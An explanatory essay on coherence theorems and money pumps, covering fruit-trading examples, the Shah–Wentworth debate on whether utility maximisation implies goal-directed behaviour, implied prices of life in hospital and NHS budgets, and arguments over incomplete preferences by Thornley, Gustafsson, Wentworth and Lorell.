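Suppose Alice buys an orange for 4 apples in the morning. At noon, she hears that this batch of oranges is stale, and in the afternoon she sells hers for 2 apples to someone who wants it for marmalade. If she had refused both trades, she would have 2 more apples and the same number of oranges. But to make that choice in the morning, she would have needed to know what she only heard at noon.

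We can judge her morning decision fairly by listing the results separately for each piece of news she might have received.

| Plan made in the morning | Result if the oranges are fresh | Result if they are stale |
|---|---|---|
| Buy, and sell again if the orange is stale | 4 fewer apples, 1 more orange | 2 fewer apples |
| Don't buy | No change | No change |

Neither plan dominates the other. Refusing would have been better if the oranges were stale, but if they were fresh, she would have missed an orange she wanted more than 4 apples. The dominance theorem applies to answers based on the same information, and an agent that learns something between two trades may change its rates without making a mistake.

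An observer may not be able to tell that this has happened. Wentworth's example is a bookmaker who changes his odds when he receives private news. Suppose he buys a ticket for 40 cents that pays a dollar if a certain horse wins. He then hears privately that the horse is lame, and sells the ticket for 15 cents. He has lost 25 cents whoever wins the race, and his trades look exactly like those of a bookmaker with inconsistent prices. The known theorems don't cover agents of this kind, which Wentworth considers a serious gap.

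The bookmaker can still face a sure loss when he changes his price in response to news. If every piece of news he might hear would bring his price below 40 cents, a customer who knew this could sell him a ticket today and buy it back for less tomorrow, making a profit whatever the news was. The bookmaker could also have predicted the fall, so he should have lowered his price already. If good news would raise his price and bad news would lower it, no such plan is certain to make money.

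Arbital's treatment of learning relies on conditional bets, where the buyer gets a refund unless some stated event happens. An agent that offers such bets has to set their prices consistently with its other prices. Wentworth accepts this but doubts that it settles how the agent should respond when the event happens. The agent sets the prices of conditional bets today, and Wentworth sees no proof that its prices tomorrow must agree with them. He thinks arguments from waste give decent support to consistent rates at any one time, but much weaker support to any rule for changing them.

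Someone testing whether an agent's rates are inconsistent can rule out private news and changes of taste as explanations by presenting all the offers together. The agent then answers each offer with the same knowledge and tastes.

### Which goods are on the list?

Another commenter on the Arbital essay imagines choosing 2 clean apples when 3 wormy ones were available. The choice is dominated if we count only apples, but not if we count clean and wormy apples as different goods. The essay allows for this, since it says that someone may prefer some particular apples to others.

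But almost any waste stops counting as waste if we divide goods finely enough. Alice gave away all 8 of her original apples and later received 5 from other people. If every apple counts as a separate good, she ended with 5 goods that she wouldn't have had if she had refused the trades, so refusing no longer dominates trading. Most of us would reject this excuse, because we doubt that she cares which apples she has. The theorem gives us no grounds for rejecting it, since it takes the list of goods as given.

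An agent might also care about what happens along the way, like a traveller who enjoys Omohundro's circular drive. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* describes an airline that claims to have money-pumped a traveller by selling her a round trip. She wanted the trip, so her list of goods includes the time between leaving and returning.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, extends this idea to show that any behaviour maximises some utility function if we allow preferences over whole histories of the world, including the agent's own actions. For any rule of behaviour, we can define a utility function that gives the agent 1 point whenever it does what the rule prescribes after the history so far, and 0 otherwise. An agent that always follows the rule gets the highest possible score. Alice's trades therefore maximise a utility function, and so does the behaviour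 of a robot that only twitches.

Shah was responding to the claim that a very capable AI system would avoid waste, would therefore maximise expected utility, and would therefore pursue goals in a way that could be dangerous. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* restates his reply in two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is directed at a goal, and concludes that behaviour can maximise a utility function without being directed at a goal. The comment accepts this argument as technically sound, but says it misses an important connection between consistent preferences and goal-directed behaviour.

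### What Shah and Wentworth dispute

In the discussion of the Arbital essay, Wentworth replied to Shah that it is "wildly misleading" to say that all behaviour can be rationalised as maximising expected utility. In his view, the theorems have content because they take certain resources as given and concern whether the agent wastes them. We say that an agent prefers X to Y if it spends resources to get from Y to X. If, whatever happened, it could have reached the same final state with fewer resources, it has wasted some. We can always find some utility function that it maximises, but only by dropping the assumption that it wants those resources.

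In his version of the pizza example, someone pays a dollar for each of three changes of topping. Her behaviour maximises something, such as a preference for a certain history of changes, but it can't come from a consistent ranking of toppings together with a wish for more money. Money can reveal the problem because amounts spent in different decisions add up, and more money is better if nothing else changes. A good must have both properties for the dominance theorem to apply to it, since the proof adds up what an agent gains and loses across all its decisions.

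Wentworth's answer doesn't restrict what a rational agent may care about, whereas Gustafsson's reply to agents that mind being pumped does. The traveller may want her round trip, and the twitching robot may be doing exactly what it is built to do. The theorem can't be used to judge either of them until someone specifies which resources they want.

Shah conceded that his slogan is misleading in isolation. He agreed that the theorems do imply something about an agent's behaviour if we assume that there are resources, that the agent doesn't care how it uses them, and that it can use them to affect things it does care about. He also agreed that it's often obvious what counts as a limited resource in a particular system. But he still rejected the abstract argument, which assumes only that a system is intelligent or consistent and concludes that it is dangerous. He complained that some presentations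 of the argument assume resources without saying so, which leads listeners to believe that mathematics alone shows AI to be a threat. Although he didn't know the formal statements of all the theorems, he was about 98% confident that none would change his objection.

Wentworth agreed that the theorems don't rule out useful machines that pursue no goals. He pointed out that people already have many tools that process information, and that describing them as utility maximisers would gain us little. He also agreed that people working on AI safety often misuse von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the best-known one about expected utility. When Shah said that he had only been arguing against the abstract version, Wentworth called this "a fair answer" and said that they were basically aligned. He still objected that many of Shah's readers had concluded that the theorems rarely apply to anything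 real. Wentworth thinks they often do, because limited resources are everywhere. Even a bacterium searching for food has to use energy and scarce molecules efficiently.

The bacterium example shows that the theorem can give testable predictions without any bargaining. Energy that a cell wastes escapes as heat instead of going to a trader. Because we can measure this waste, and chose energy as the resource before looking at the cell's behaviour, the prediction that cells trade energy against other resources at consistent rates could turn out to be false, as Wentworth recognises. Shah's construction can't fail in this way, because it derives the utility function from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Specifying the goods before observing behaviour largely resolves the dispute. Alice's trades are wasteful if we have already specified that she wants apples and oranges, but we can't use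 the theorem to find waste if we choose the goods afterwards to fit whatever she did.

This leaves open how to choose the list for an unfamiliar agent. Wentworth's practical reason for including things like energy and money is that agents with very different aims can all use them. He acknowledges that the theorems don't contain this argument and that making it takes several difficult steps.

Wentworth would prefer a theorem that derives the resources instead of assuming them. His sketch begins with an agent that makes decisions in several loosely connected areas. A household, for example, might decide separately about food, heating and holidays. Its food shopping affects its holiday plans mainly through the amount of money left over. Money would therefore count as a resource because it summarises how decisions in one area limit the options in another. A household that wastes no money on food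 leaves itself as much freedom as possible elsewhere. Wentworth offers this only as a guess, and thinks the real coherence theorem has yet to be discovered. One test he proposes for such a theory is to give someone a simulated world with strange physics and ask for a program that finds the resources in it, though he doesn't know how to write one himself.

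## How can a budget put a money price on a life?

An agent's choices can imply a money price for something even if the agent doesn't want money. In the Arbital essay, Yudkowsky describes a hospital administrator, Robert, who has $100 million to spend and cares only about how many lives he saves. His long list of options includes these three.

| Option | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
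| Train nurses in hygiene | $10,000 | 100 | $100 |
| Buy a dialysis machine | $100,000 | 3 | about $33,000 |
| Buy a liver for Johnny, who is five | $1,000,000 | 1 | $1,000,000 |

To save as many lives as possible, Robert ranks the options by lives saved per dollar and works down the list until the money runs out. Suppose it runs out at options that cost $500,000 per life. He has funded every option that costs less per life and none that costs more, so Johnny doesn't get a liver. Robert has made the same choices as someone who will pay up to $500,000 to save a life.

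If no such figure fits Robert's choices, he could have saved more lives with the same money. Suppose he pays $1.2 million for an option that saves 2 lives and turns down three others that would each save one life for $400,000. He could have spent the $1.2 million on those three and saved 3 lives. This is a simple case of the dominance theorem, since he wants only one thing.

The price comes from the *opportunity cost* of the money, which is what it would have achieved in its best alternative use. At the cut-off, every $500,000 that Robert spends on one thing could have saved a life if he had spent it on another. Paying for Johnny's liver would save one life, but the same money would save two others.

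The price therefore depends on his budget and options as well as on what he cares about. With another $50 million, he would work further down the list and might end up paying $700,000 per life, though he would value lives no more than before. A cheap new vaccine that used part of his budget could lower the price, because he would have to drop his least cost-effective purchases to pay for it.

### Gaps and large options

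Suppose Robert accepts every option below $500,000 per life, rejects every option above $600,000, and has no options in between. Any price in that gap, such as $510,000 or $590,000, fits his choices equally well. The gap is wider when he has fewer options. If he had only $110,000 and the three options in the table, he would buy the training and the dialysis machine, and any price from about $33,000 to $1 million would fit.

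Expensive options complicate the rule. In Yudkowsky's examples, Robert can't afford an option that saves 100,000 lives for $200 million, although it costs only $2,000 per life. With his last $4 million, he can't afford to save 15 lives for $5 million, so he saves 8 lives for $4 million. Yudkowsky says Robert is still buying the best options he can afford at his price.

But buying the options that cost the least per life first can be a mistake. Suppose Robert has $10 million left. One option saves 30 lives for $6 million, and two others save 20 lives each for $5 million each. The first costs the least per life, but if he buys it, he can't afford either of the others. He saves 40 lives if he buys the other two instead. No single price per life fits this choice, because he has turned down lives at $200,000 each and bought others at $250,000.

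As with Alice's 1,000 offers, this matters little when every option is small. If no option costs more than $1 million, and the first one Robert can't afford costs $500,000 per life, his leftover money would have saved fewer than 2 more lives.

### Young lives and old lives

Robert might value the life of one 10-year-old as much as the lives of five 70-year-olds. He could then move $100,000 from a programme that saves 8 older people to one that saves 2 children. This saves 6 fewer lives, but by his weights the 2 children count as much as 10 older people. He now ranks options by weighted lives per dollar, so his cut-off implies a different price for each age group. If he pays up to $100,000 to save an older person, he pays up to $500,000 to save a child.

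Now suppose he also gives up saving 1 child elsewhere to save 2 older people, at the same cost. His first decision implies that a child counts for at least 4 older people, and the second that a child counts for at most 2. If he undid half of the first decision and all of the second, he would save 2 more older people and just as many children, without spending more money.

Robert can choose the weight, just as he can choose how many apples an orange is worth to him. He could even value 10-year-old girls more than 10-year-old boys and still waste no lives by his own standard, as long as he used a consistent rate.

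### Why putting a price on Johnny makes people angry

Yudkowsky took Robert and Johnny from an experiment with 228 participants in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000). The paper is about *sacred values*, which a community treats as too important to trade for ordinary goods. A *taboo trade-off* sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as a life against money, while a *tragic trade-off* sets two sacred values against each other.

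Each participant read one of eight versions of the story. In the taboo versions, Robert could pay for Johnny's transplant or spend the $1 million on other hospital needs, such as better equipment and higher salaries. In the tragic versions, he had to give a single liver to either Johnny or an equally sick six-year-old. The versions also varied in which option he chose and whether he found the decision quick and easy or slow and difficult. Participants' ratings gave an outrage score from 1 to 7.

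| Robert's decision | Quick and easy | Slow and difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Spends the money on the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Spends the money on Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Chooses between two children (average) | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Participants' reactions to Robert depended heavily on what he chose, so Yudkowsky's report that most of them got angry at him for even considering the question is too simple. They did think worse of him for deliberating a long time, even when he went on to save Johnny, but they thought better of him for it when he had to choose between two children.

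Tetlock and colleagues suggest that some relationships require us to refuse certain comparisons. Someone who puts a price on a friendship, for example, shows that they aren't much of a friend. This may be a good reason for Robert not to think about prices, but his choices still have an opportunity cost.

The taboo versions also never mentioned that better equipment might save lives. With that information, Robert's choice looks more like a tragic trade-off. In *Thinking the unthinkable*, Tetlock (2003) reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off when someone redescribes it as tragic or routine. The participants judged Robert and didn't divide a budget themselves, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they would have spent the money consistently.

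### How many more lives could the same money save?

Robert controls a single budget, but in most countries many separate bodies pay to prevent early deaths. Tammy Tengs and colleagues collected cost estimates for 587 measures in the United States in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995). Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved. The median cost per year of life saved was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances.

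These differences don't show waste by themselves, because the expensive measures may not be in use. In a 1996 study, Tengs and John Graham therefore took 185 of the measures and estimated how widely each was used. According to Tengs's later summary for the NCPA, an American think tank, the measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures could have saved about 1,230,000. That plan had a cut-off like Robert's, at about $600,000 per year of life.

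In one of Tengs's examples, controls on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million per year of life saved. If $45,000 a year went instead to screening untested black newborns for sickle cell disease, the newborns would gain 192 years of life. At that cost, the phosphorus workers would lose about three days in total.

Tengs and Graham estimated that a full reallocation could save another 60,200 lives a year, and Graham called the existing pattern "statistical murder". The legal scholar Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, objected that much of the money to be reallocated wasn't being spent. Tengs and Graham's study included 90 environmental measures, 79 of which the US Environmental Protection Agency had never implemented. Yet Tengs said that the study had assumed no use at all for only 20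 of its 185 measures, so it must have counted at least 59 of the unimplemented ones as partly in use. Tengs replied that, according to the experts she consulted, some firms might have adopted such controls without regulation. Heinzerling thought this implausible for such expensive controls.

She also found that some measures appeared several times with different cost estimates, and the phosphorus controls appeared five times. The study counted only years of life, so it left out the benefits of preventing non-fatal illness or damage to ecosystems. It also reduced the value of future years by 5% for each year of delay, so a year of life 42 years from now counted for about an eighth of a year today. This favours measures that save people soon over those that prevent cancer decades later.

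The 60,200 figure is unreliable because the study may have reallocated money that nobody was spending and left out some of what the spending bought. The objection to discounting is different, because someone who values future years less can apply that weight consistently, as Robert can with older people, but others may reject the weight.

### Two prices in one health service

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) publishes a price range for health. It recommends which new medicines the National Health Service (NHS) should fund, and measures their benefits in *quality-adjusted life years*, or QALYs. One QALY is a year in perfect health, or an equivalent combination of longer life and better health.

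For many years, NICE's standard range was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. *NICE Methods Changes* (DIA Global Forum, 2026) explains that a medicine was supposed to cost less than £20,000 per QALY. Between £20,000 and £30,000, NICE also considered other factors, such as how innovative the medicine was and how uncertain the evidence was. In December 2025, NICE (2025) announced that the government would raise the range to £25,000 to £35,000, and the change took effect in April 2026. It was the first formal rise since NICE began in 1999. *Why raising NHS spending on new drugs by 25%* (Edwards, 2026) describes it as part of a deal to avoid threatened US tariffs. NICE expects to approve three to five medicines a year beyond the roughly 70 treatments it already recommends.

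Robert's cut-off is where his money runs out, but NICE's range wasn't calculated this way. *Country-Level Cost-Effectiveness Thresholds* points out that such thresholds have generally not reflected what health services give up elsewhere, and seem to be based more on what people would pay for better health. Knowing what people would pay can help a government decide how much to spend on health in total. But to divide a fixed budget, we need to know how much the NHS pays for one more QALY from the services that a new medicine would displace.

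*The cost-per-QALY threshold in England* lists several estimates of this cost. Claxton and colleagues first put it at £18,317 for 2007/8, then revised this to £12,936. Two later studies, covering 2003/4 to 2012/13, gave ranges of £5,000–£15,000 and £5,000–£10,000. These figures are for past years, so rising costs may explain part of the gap between them and NICE's current range. But according to *Resource allocation in public sector programmes*, the UK health department also appears to use £15,000 per QALY for projects other than health technology assessments. The government considered the same figure for vaccination programmes but rejected it.

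If existing services produce a QALY for £15,000, a medicine priced at £30,000 per QALY displaces 2 QALYs for each one it provides. A medicine at the new upper limit of £35,000 displaces about 2.3. If £35 million were spent on that second medicine, its patients would gain 1,000 QALYs and other patients would lose about 2,330.

*Population health impact of new drugs* (Naci, Murphy, Woods and colleagues, 2024) estimated the total effect of the new drugs that NICE recommended from 2000 to 2020. LSE's *More health lost than gained from NHS spending on new medicines* (2024) puts the gain at 3.75 million QALYs. The drugs cost an extra £75.1 billion, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Approval of new NHS drugs results in population health ‘trade-offs’*, and the same money could have produced about 5 million QALYs from existing services. On average, the NHS paid about £20,000 for each QALY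 from new drugs when it could have bought one from existing services for about £15,000.

The result depends on the second of these prices, so we can recalculate it for others.

| Cost of a QALY from existing services | QALYs given up | Net effect of the new drugs |
|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | 7.5 million | 3.8 million lost |
| £15,000 | 5.0 million | 1.3 million lost |
| £18,317 | 4.1 million | 0.35 million lost |
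| £20,000 | 3.8 million | about zero |

The researchers calculated the lost QALYs rather than observing them directly. Euronews (2024) gives the example of trastuzumab, a stomach cancer drug that cost about £43,200 per healthy year gained. In the analysis, each of those years displaced 2.88 healthy years elsewhere, which is £43,200 divided by £15,000. The researchers didn't link the loss to any particular service. The patients who gain are easier to count. Marshall (2026), in *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*, reports an estimate of their number from the ABPI, the industry's trade body.

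The calculation also assumes that the NHS has a fixed budget, spends all of it and can't pay for new drugs by becoming more efficient. A Welsh study, *Opportunity costs and local health service spending decisions*, found all these assumptions questionable. If new drugs bring extra money into the NHS, they displace less care. But money from efficiency savings still has an opportunity cost, because the NHS could have spent it on something else. The ABPI points out that companies pay back spending on branded medicines above an agreed rate of growth. If the £75.1 billion leaves out some of these repayments, it overstates the cost.

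The cost per QALY may also differ among existing services. Edwards, a health economist, cites research suggesting that £3 billion spent on preventing illness could produce 618,000 QALYs, about three times as many as treatment would. That is about £4,900 per QALY for prevention and £15,000 for treatment. The £35,000 that buys one QALY from a medicine at NICE's upper limit would therefore buy about seven through prevention. This advantage would probably shrink as the NHS used up the best opportunities for prevention.

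### When fairness explains the difference

A health service may have good reasons to pay more for some QALYs than for others. NICE allows prices about 10% higher on average for some treatments that can cure a disease. It can pay more where health inequalities are large, as with gene editing for sickle cell disease. For ultra-rare diseases, its range is £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY.

Such differences are consistent if they reflect who benefits. Suppose the NHS pays £15,000 for an ordinary QALY and gives a QALY twice the usual weight when it goes to someone severely ill. It should then pay up to £30,000 for a severely ill patient's QALY, whether it comes from a drug, an operation or better nursing. But if the NHS pays £30,000 per QALY for a new drug and only £15,000 for surgery on equally ill patients, severity can't explain the difference. If it moved £30 million from the drug to surgery,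 those patients would lose 1,000 QALYs and gain 2,000. Fairness might still matter if the two treatments reached different people within the group, but we would then need to say which people should have priority and apply that priority to both treatments.

Uncertainty about a treatment's effects can also justify a different price, if the NHS makes the same allowance for every treatment with equally uncertain effects. Different prices are harder to justify by uncertainty about the opportunity cost. Nobody knows exactly how much an extra QALY from existing services costs, but if officials assume £15,000 in one decision and £30,000 in another, and the same services would lose the money both times, at least one of those figures is wrong.

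The government might also be paying to support the pharmaceutical industry. It stated this aim when it announced the higher range, so it isn't a justification added later. In that case, the policy is wasteful only if the government could have given the industry as much support with less loss of health. According to Edwards, NICE's own chief executive has said there are better ways to support investment in the life sciences.

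None of these reasons obviously applies to a difference within NICE itself. The government has confirmed the higher range only for technology appraisals, which mostly assess medicines, and not for NICE's clinical guidelines or its separate programme for other health technology. The NHS could therefore pay £5,000 more for the same QALY simply because a different programme assessed the treatment. NICE has proposed using the higher range across all its guidance, which would remove this difference but leave the gap between NICE's range and the cost of a QALY from existing services.

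## Must an agent have a price for every pair of goods?

A health service that pays £15,000 for a QALY in one programme and £35,000 in another has two prices for the same thing. An agent can also have no exact price, as when it thinks an orange is worth between 1 and 3 apples and can't narrow this down. It then prefers one bundle to another only if that bundle is worth more at every price in the range. We only need to check the two ends of the range, because the difference in value between two bundles changes at a constant rate as the price changes.

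| Bundles compared | Values if an orange is worth 1 apple | Values if an orange is worth 3 apples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 apples and 2 oranges, or 2 apples and 3 oranges | 8 and 5 | 12 and 11 | Prefers the first bundle |
| 4 apples and 2 oranges, or 2 apples and 3 oranges | 6 and 5 | 10 and 11 | No ranking |

This agent has *incomplete preferences*, meaning that for some pairs of options, it neither prefers one nor considers them equally good. Expected utility theory rules out such preferences with the *completeness* axiom, which requires the agent to either prefer one of any two options or consider them equally good.

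We can test whether an agent considers two options equally good or simply doesn't rank them by slightly improving one. Suppose the agent has no preference between an orange and 2 apples, and still has none when offered 2.5 apples instead of 2. It doesn't rank the orange against the 2 apples, because if it had considered them equally good, it would have preferred 2.5 apples to the orange. The philosopher Elliott Thornley gives the example of choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone who is torn between them may be just as torn if the egg comes with a dollar.

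No single utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to give the orange the same number as both 2 apples and 2.5 apples, although the agent prefers 2.5 apples to 2. Instead, we can use a set of utility functions, one for each price from 1 to 3. Similarly, Nau proves in *The shape of incomplete preferences* that, for uncertain prospects in general, a standard list of axioms without completeness leads to a convex set of expected-utility functions instead of a single one.

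An agent can have a preference between two options it hasn't compared. *Money-Pump Arguments* defines a preference as a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them, much as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing all the answers. The agent's preferences have a gap only if it would still have no ranking after comparing the options.

### How a price range can cost an apple

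Suppose the agent has 3 apples and 1 orange. A trader offers it 1.5 apples for the orange and will then sell it an orange for 2.5 apples.

| Step | Apples | Oranges |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 1 |
| Gives the orange for 1.5 apples | 4.5 | 0 |
| Gives 2.5 apples for an orange | 2 | 1 |

Neither trade goes against the agent's preferences, because both rates are within its range. But together the trades leave it with one apple fewer than it started with. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump of this kind in 1997.

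The trader can't rely on the agent making both trades, though, because its preferences don't require it to make either. If the agent tossed a coin over each offer, it would accept both and lose the apple one time in four. One time in four it would sell the orange and keep the apples, and half the time it would refuse the first offer. An agent with cyclic preferences, by contrast, prefers to accept every trade in a money pump.

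### Thornley's objection to the coherence theorems

Thornley argued in 2023 that this gap undermines the argument, which Rohin Shah had disputed, that an agent that avoids waste must maximise expected utility. The argument relies on the claim that certain theorems show that any agent is liable to choose dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. Thornley checked the theorems that people cite and found none that supports this claim.

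| Result | Does it mention dominated choices or sure losses? | Why it doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey | No | They take axioms about preferences, including completeness, as given |
| Cox's theorem | No | It concerns degrees of belief |
| Dutch book arguments | Yes | They restrict beliefs, not preferences |
| Complete class theorem | Yes | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

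Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro claimed to derive expected utility from the absence of vulnerabilities rather than from axioms. According to Thornley, the paper overlooks completeness and so assumes that preferences without cycles rank every pair of options.

Shah replied that such theorems do exist, and proved a small one. Suppose a function gives the amount an agent would pay to move from any possible world to any other, and the agent never pays a positive total for a round trip. Then if the agent would pay to move from one world to a second, and from the second to a third, it must demand money to move from the third back to the first. Shah pointed out that this theorem assumes completeness without stating it, because the function gives an amount for every pair of worlds. He thought Thornley was asking too much of brief descriptions of theorems, which always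 leave out some assumptions. Thornley accepted the theorem but noted that it rules out cycles without establishing expected utility. By the end they agreed on the mathematics but not on whether people had made a serious error.

The dominance theorem avoids Thornley's objection because it starts from an agent's answers to offers and doesn't assume that the agent can rank every bundle. But it only gives us prices that fit those answers, which isn't enough to establish the claim.

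### A policy that prevents the loss

Thornley proposes that an agent with incomplete preferences never choose an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. After selling its orange for 1.5 apples, the agent has 4.5 apples and has turned down 3 apples and 1 orange. It would then refuse to pay 2.5 apples for an orange, because that would leave it with 2 apples and 1 orange, which it ranks below what it turned down. It would buy an orange back for 1.5 apples or less.

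The policy never makes the agent act against a preference, provided that its preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming and it has foresight. Suppose the agent turns down A and then has to choose between B and C. With foresight, it would have turned down A only if at least one of B and C wasn't worse than A. If B is worse than A, the policy requires the agent to choose C, which would go against its preferences only if it preferred B to C. But then, by transitivity, it would also prefer A to C. Both B and C would be worse than A, so the agent wouldn't have turned down A in the first place.

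Unlike a resolute agent with cyclic preferences, this agent only has to settle choices that its preferences leave open.

We can test the policy on the two offers that Ben refused. One stall offers 2.5 apples for an orange, and another then offers an orange for 1.5 apples. The agent again starts with 3 apples and 1 orange.

| Answers | Apples | Oranges | Prices for an orange that fit the answers |
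|---|---|---|---|
| Sells, then refuses to buy | 5.5 | 0 | At most 1.5 apples |
| Sells, then buys | 4 | 1 | From 1.5 to 2.5 apples |
| Refuses to sell, then buys | 1.5 | 2 | At least 2.5 apples |
| Refuses both | 3 | 1 | None |

An agent that refuses both offers misses out on a free apple. So if it refuses to sell at the first stall, it must buy at the second. The other three outcomes are all acceptable, because the agent doesn't rank any of them below another.

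The policy has this result only if "turning down an option" includes turning down a series of trades. If we count only the bundle on offer at the first stall, the agent turned down 5.5 apples, which it doesn't rank above 3 apples and 1 orange. It could then refuse both offers without breaking the policy. Thornley later proposed a broader rule, which he calls Caprice, that also covers cases in which a series of trades would have left the agent with more. To apply this rule, the agent has to recognise at the first stall that making both trades would give it an extra apple.

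### What the dominance theorem leaves open

In the table, each acceptable pair of answers fits some price for an orange, as the dominance theorem implies. But the agent needn't have had any price in mind. Before the first offer, it could have given any of the three acceptable pairs, and the prices that fit the first pair don't fit the third. The theorem implies that some price fits the choices the agent made, but that price may not fit the choices it could have made instead.

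Fewer prices fit an agent's choices as we consider more of those choices together. Suppose the agent sells an orange for 1.5 apples on Monday and buys one for 2.5 on Tuesday. Each choice fits a price in its range, but no single price fits both, and the agent ends up with the same number of oranges but one fewer apple. If it knew about both offers on Monday, its policy should have prevented this loss. An agent that plans a lifetime of small, divisible trades to avoid such losses will therefore make trades that fit a single price, even if its preferences never determined which one.

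Thornley gives an example in which incompleteness does show in behaviour. The agent swaps A for B, swaps B back for A, and then refuses to swap A for an improved version of B. For instance, it might sell an orange for 2 apples, buy it back for 2, and then refuse to sell it for 2.25. No single price is consistent with all three answers. If the three offers are separate, the agent could have gained a quarter of an apple by refusing the first and accepting the other two. But if the agent could buy the orange back only because it had sold it, no other series of answers would have left it with more apples and as many oranges. The dominance theorem doesn't apply here, because the agent couldn't have combined its answers freely.

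Yudkowsky replied to Thornley that whenever an agent has no preference between two goods, a trader can swap them in whichever direction helps to complete a money pump, and the agent has no reason to object. But the policy does give the agent a reason to object when a swap would leave it with less than it has already turned down. The agent accepts other swaps between unranked options.

Yudkowsky also asked for an example of a powerful agent that avoids dominated choices but can't be described as an expected utility maximiser. He compared the agents Thornley had in mind to a rock, which can't lose anything it wants because it wants nothing. The comparison doesn't fit the agent at the stalls, which wants more of both fruits and never refuses a free apple. But Yudkowsky could fairly reply that an observer who saw only its choices that morning could describe them with a single price.

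### Gustafsson's argument for completeness

Gustafsson recognises that a pump isn't a convincing way to exploit an agent that may turn down a trade, so he constructs one in which the agent pays as a precaution. Suppose the agent with the price range has 3 apples and 1 orange and gets up to four offers, ending when it accepts one. As before, we start with the last offer.

| Offer | Result of accepting | Possible results of refusing | Choice |
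|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Swap the orange for 1.75 apples | 4.75 apples | 3 apples and 1 orange | Either |
| 3. Swap the orange for 2 apples | 5 apples | 4.75 apples, or 3 apples and 1 orange | Accepts |
| 2. Pay half an apple | 2.5 apples and 1 orange | 5 apples | Either |
| 1. Pay a quarter of an apple | 2.75 apples and 1 orange | 2.5 apples and 1 orange, or 5 apples | Accepts |

The agent accepts the third offer because refusing might lead to 4.75 apples, which is worse than 5, and can't lead to anything it prefers to 5 apples. At the first offer, refusing might leave it with its orange and half an apple less, and can't lead to anything it prefers to the result of accepting. So it pays a quarter of an apple, although it could have kept all its fruit by refusing every offer.

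The argument depends on a principle of precaution, on which an agent shouldn't take a step if it might leave the agent with something worse than a safe alternative and can't get it anything better. Gustafsson derives this principle from the simpler pump, in which an agent sells its orange and buys it back at a loss. At least one of the two trades must be irrational. He thinks it can't be the second, because the original fruit is no longer available by then, and the agent doesn't prefer the 4.5 apples it gives up to the 2 apples and 1 orange it gets. So it must be the first, in which the agent gave up its original fruit. Whether that trade is rational can't depend on what the agent does later, so it is irrational even if the agent then refuses the second.

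Thornley's policy blocks this argument. An agent that has refused 2 apples for its orange won't accept 1.75, and one that has refused to give a quarter of an apple won't give half. If it knows this about itself, it doesn't need to take precautions. It can refuse the first two offers at no risk and end with either 5 apples or its original fruit.

*Money-Pump Arguments* considers a similar policy, the *Conservative Approach*, under which an agent follows its plan unless it prefers to deviate. Gustafsson grants that his argument for completeness fails if rationality requires this policy, but he doesn't see what would be irrational about deviating without such a preference. By the fourth offer, the agent can no longer get 2 apples for its orange, so he thinks it has no reason to refuse 1.75 apples.

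That reply matters less to Thornley, who asks what a capable agent would do, not what rationality requires. Even if accepting 1.75 apples would be rational, an agent that reliably refuses them avoids the loss without acting against any preference. To predict that capable agents will have complete preferences, we would need to show that they won't adopt such a policy, and Gustafsson's argument doesn't show this.

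If agents can reasonably leave some options unranked, most of his wider case for expected utility is also in doubt. His arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, although his argument against cycles of strict preference does not.

### Would the agent gain by filling the gaps?

Wentworth once held that incomplete preferences needn't cause waste. He and David Lorell argue the opposite in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). Their example is a pair of friends who share a pizza and change the topping only if both agree.

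| Topping | Value to John | Value to David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni. They therefore can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. As a pair, they have incomplete preferences, because they rank pepperoni above mushroom but don't rank anchovy against either.

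Before anyone offers them a trade, John and David can sign a contract in which John agrees to allow changes from mushroom to anchovy, and David agrees to allow changes from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair then ranks pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom third.

This might favour one of them if one kind of offer is more common, so Wentworth and Lorell make the promises random. Suppose the pair has a 10% chance of being able to swap mushroom for anchovy and a 30% chance of being able to swap anchovy for pepperoni. If John's promise always holds and David's holds a third of the time, each swap happens 10% of the time. The chance of ending with anchovy stays the same, while the chance of pepperoni rises by 10 percentage points and the chance of mushroom falls by the same amount. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with such gaps in its preferences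 has a reason to commit itself to filling them. They call these preferences *strongly incomplete*, and show that any preferences without this pattern can be represented by a utility function.

Thornley replies that the loss comes from the veto rule. Like Ben, the pair refuses every trade between options it doesn't rank. If it followed the Caprice rule and knew both changes would be available, it would accept the first to get the second. It would end up with pepperoni without having to decide whether anchovy is better than mushroom.

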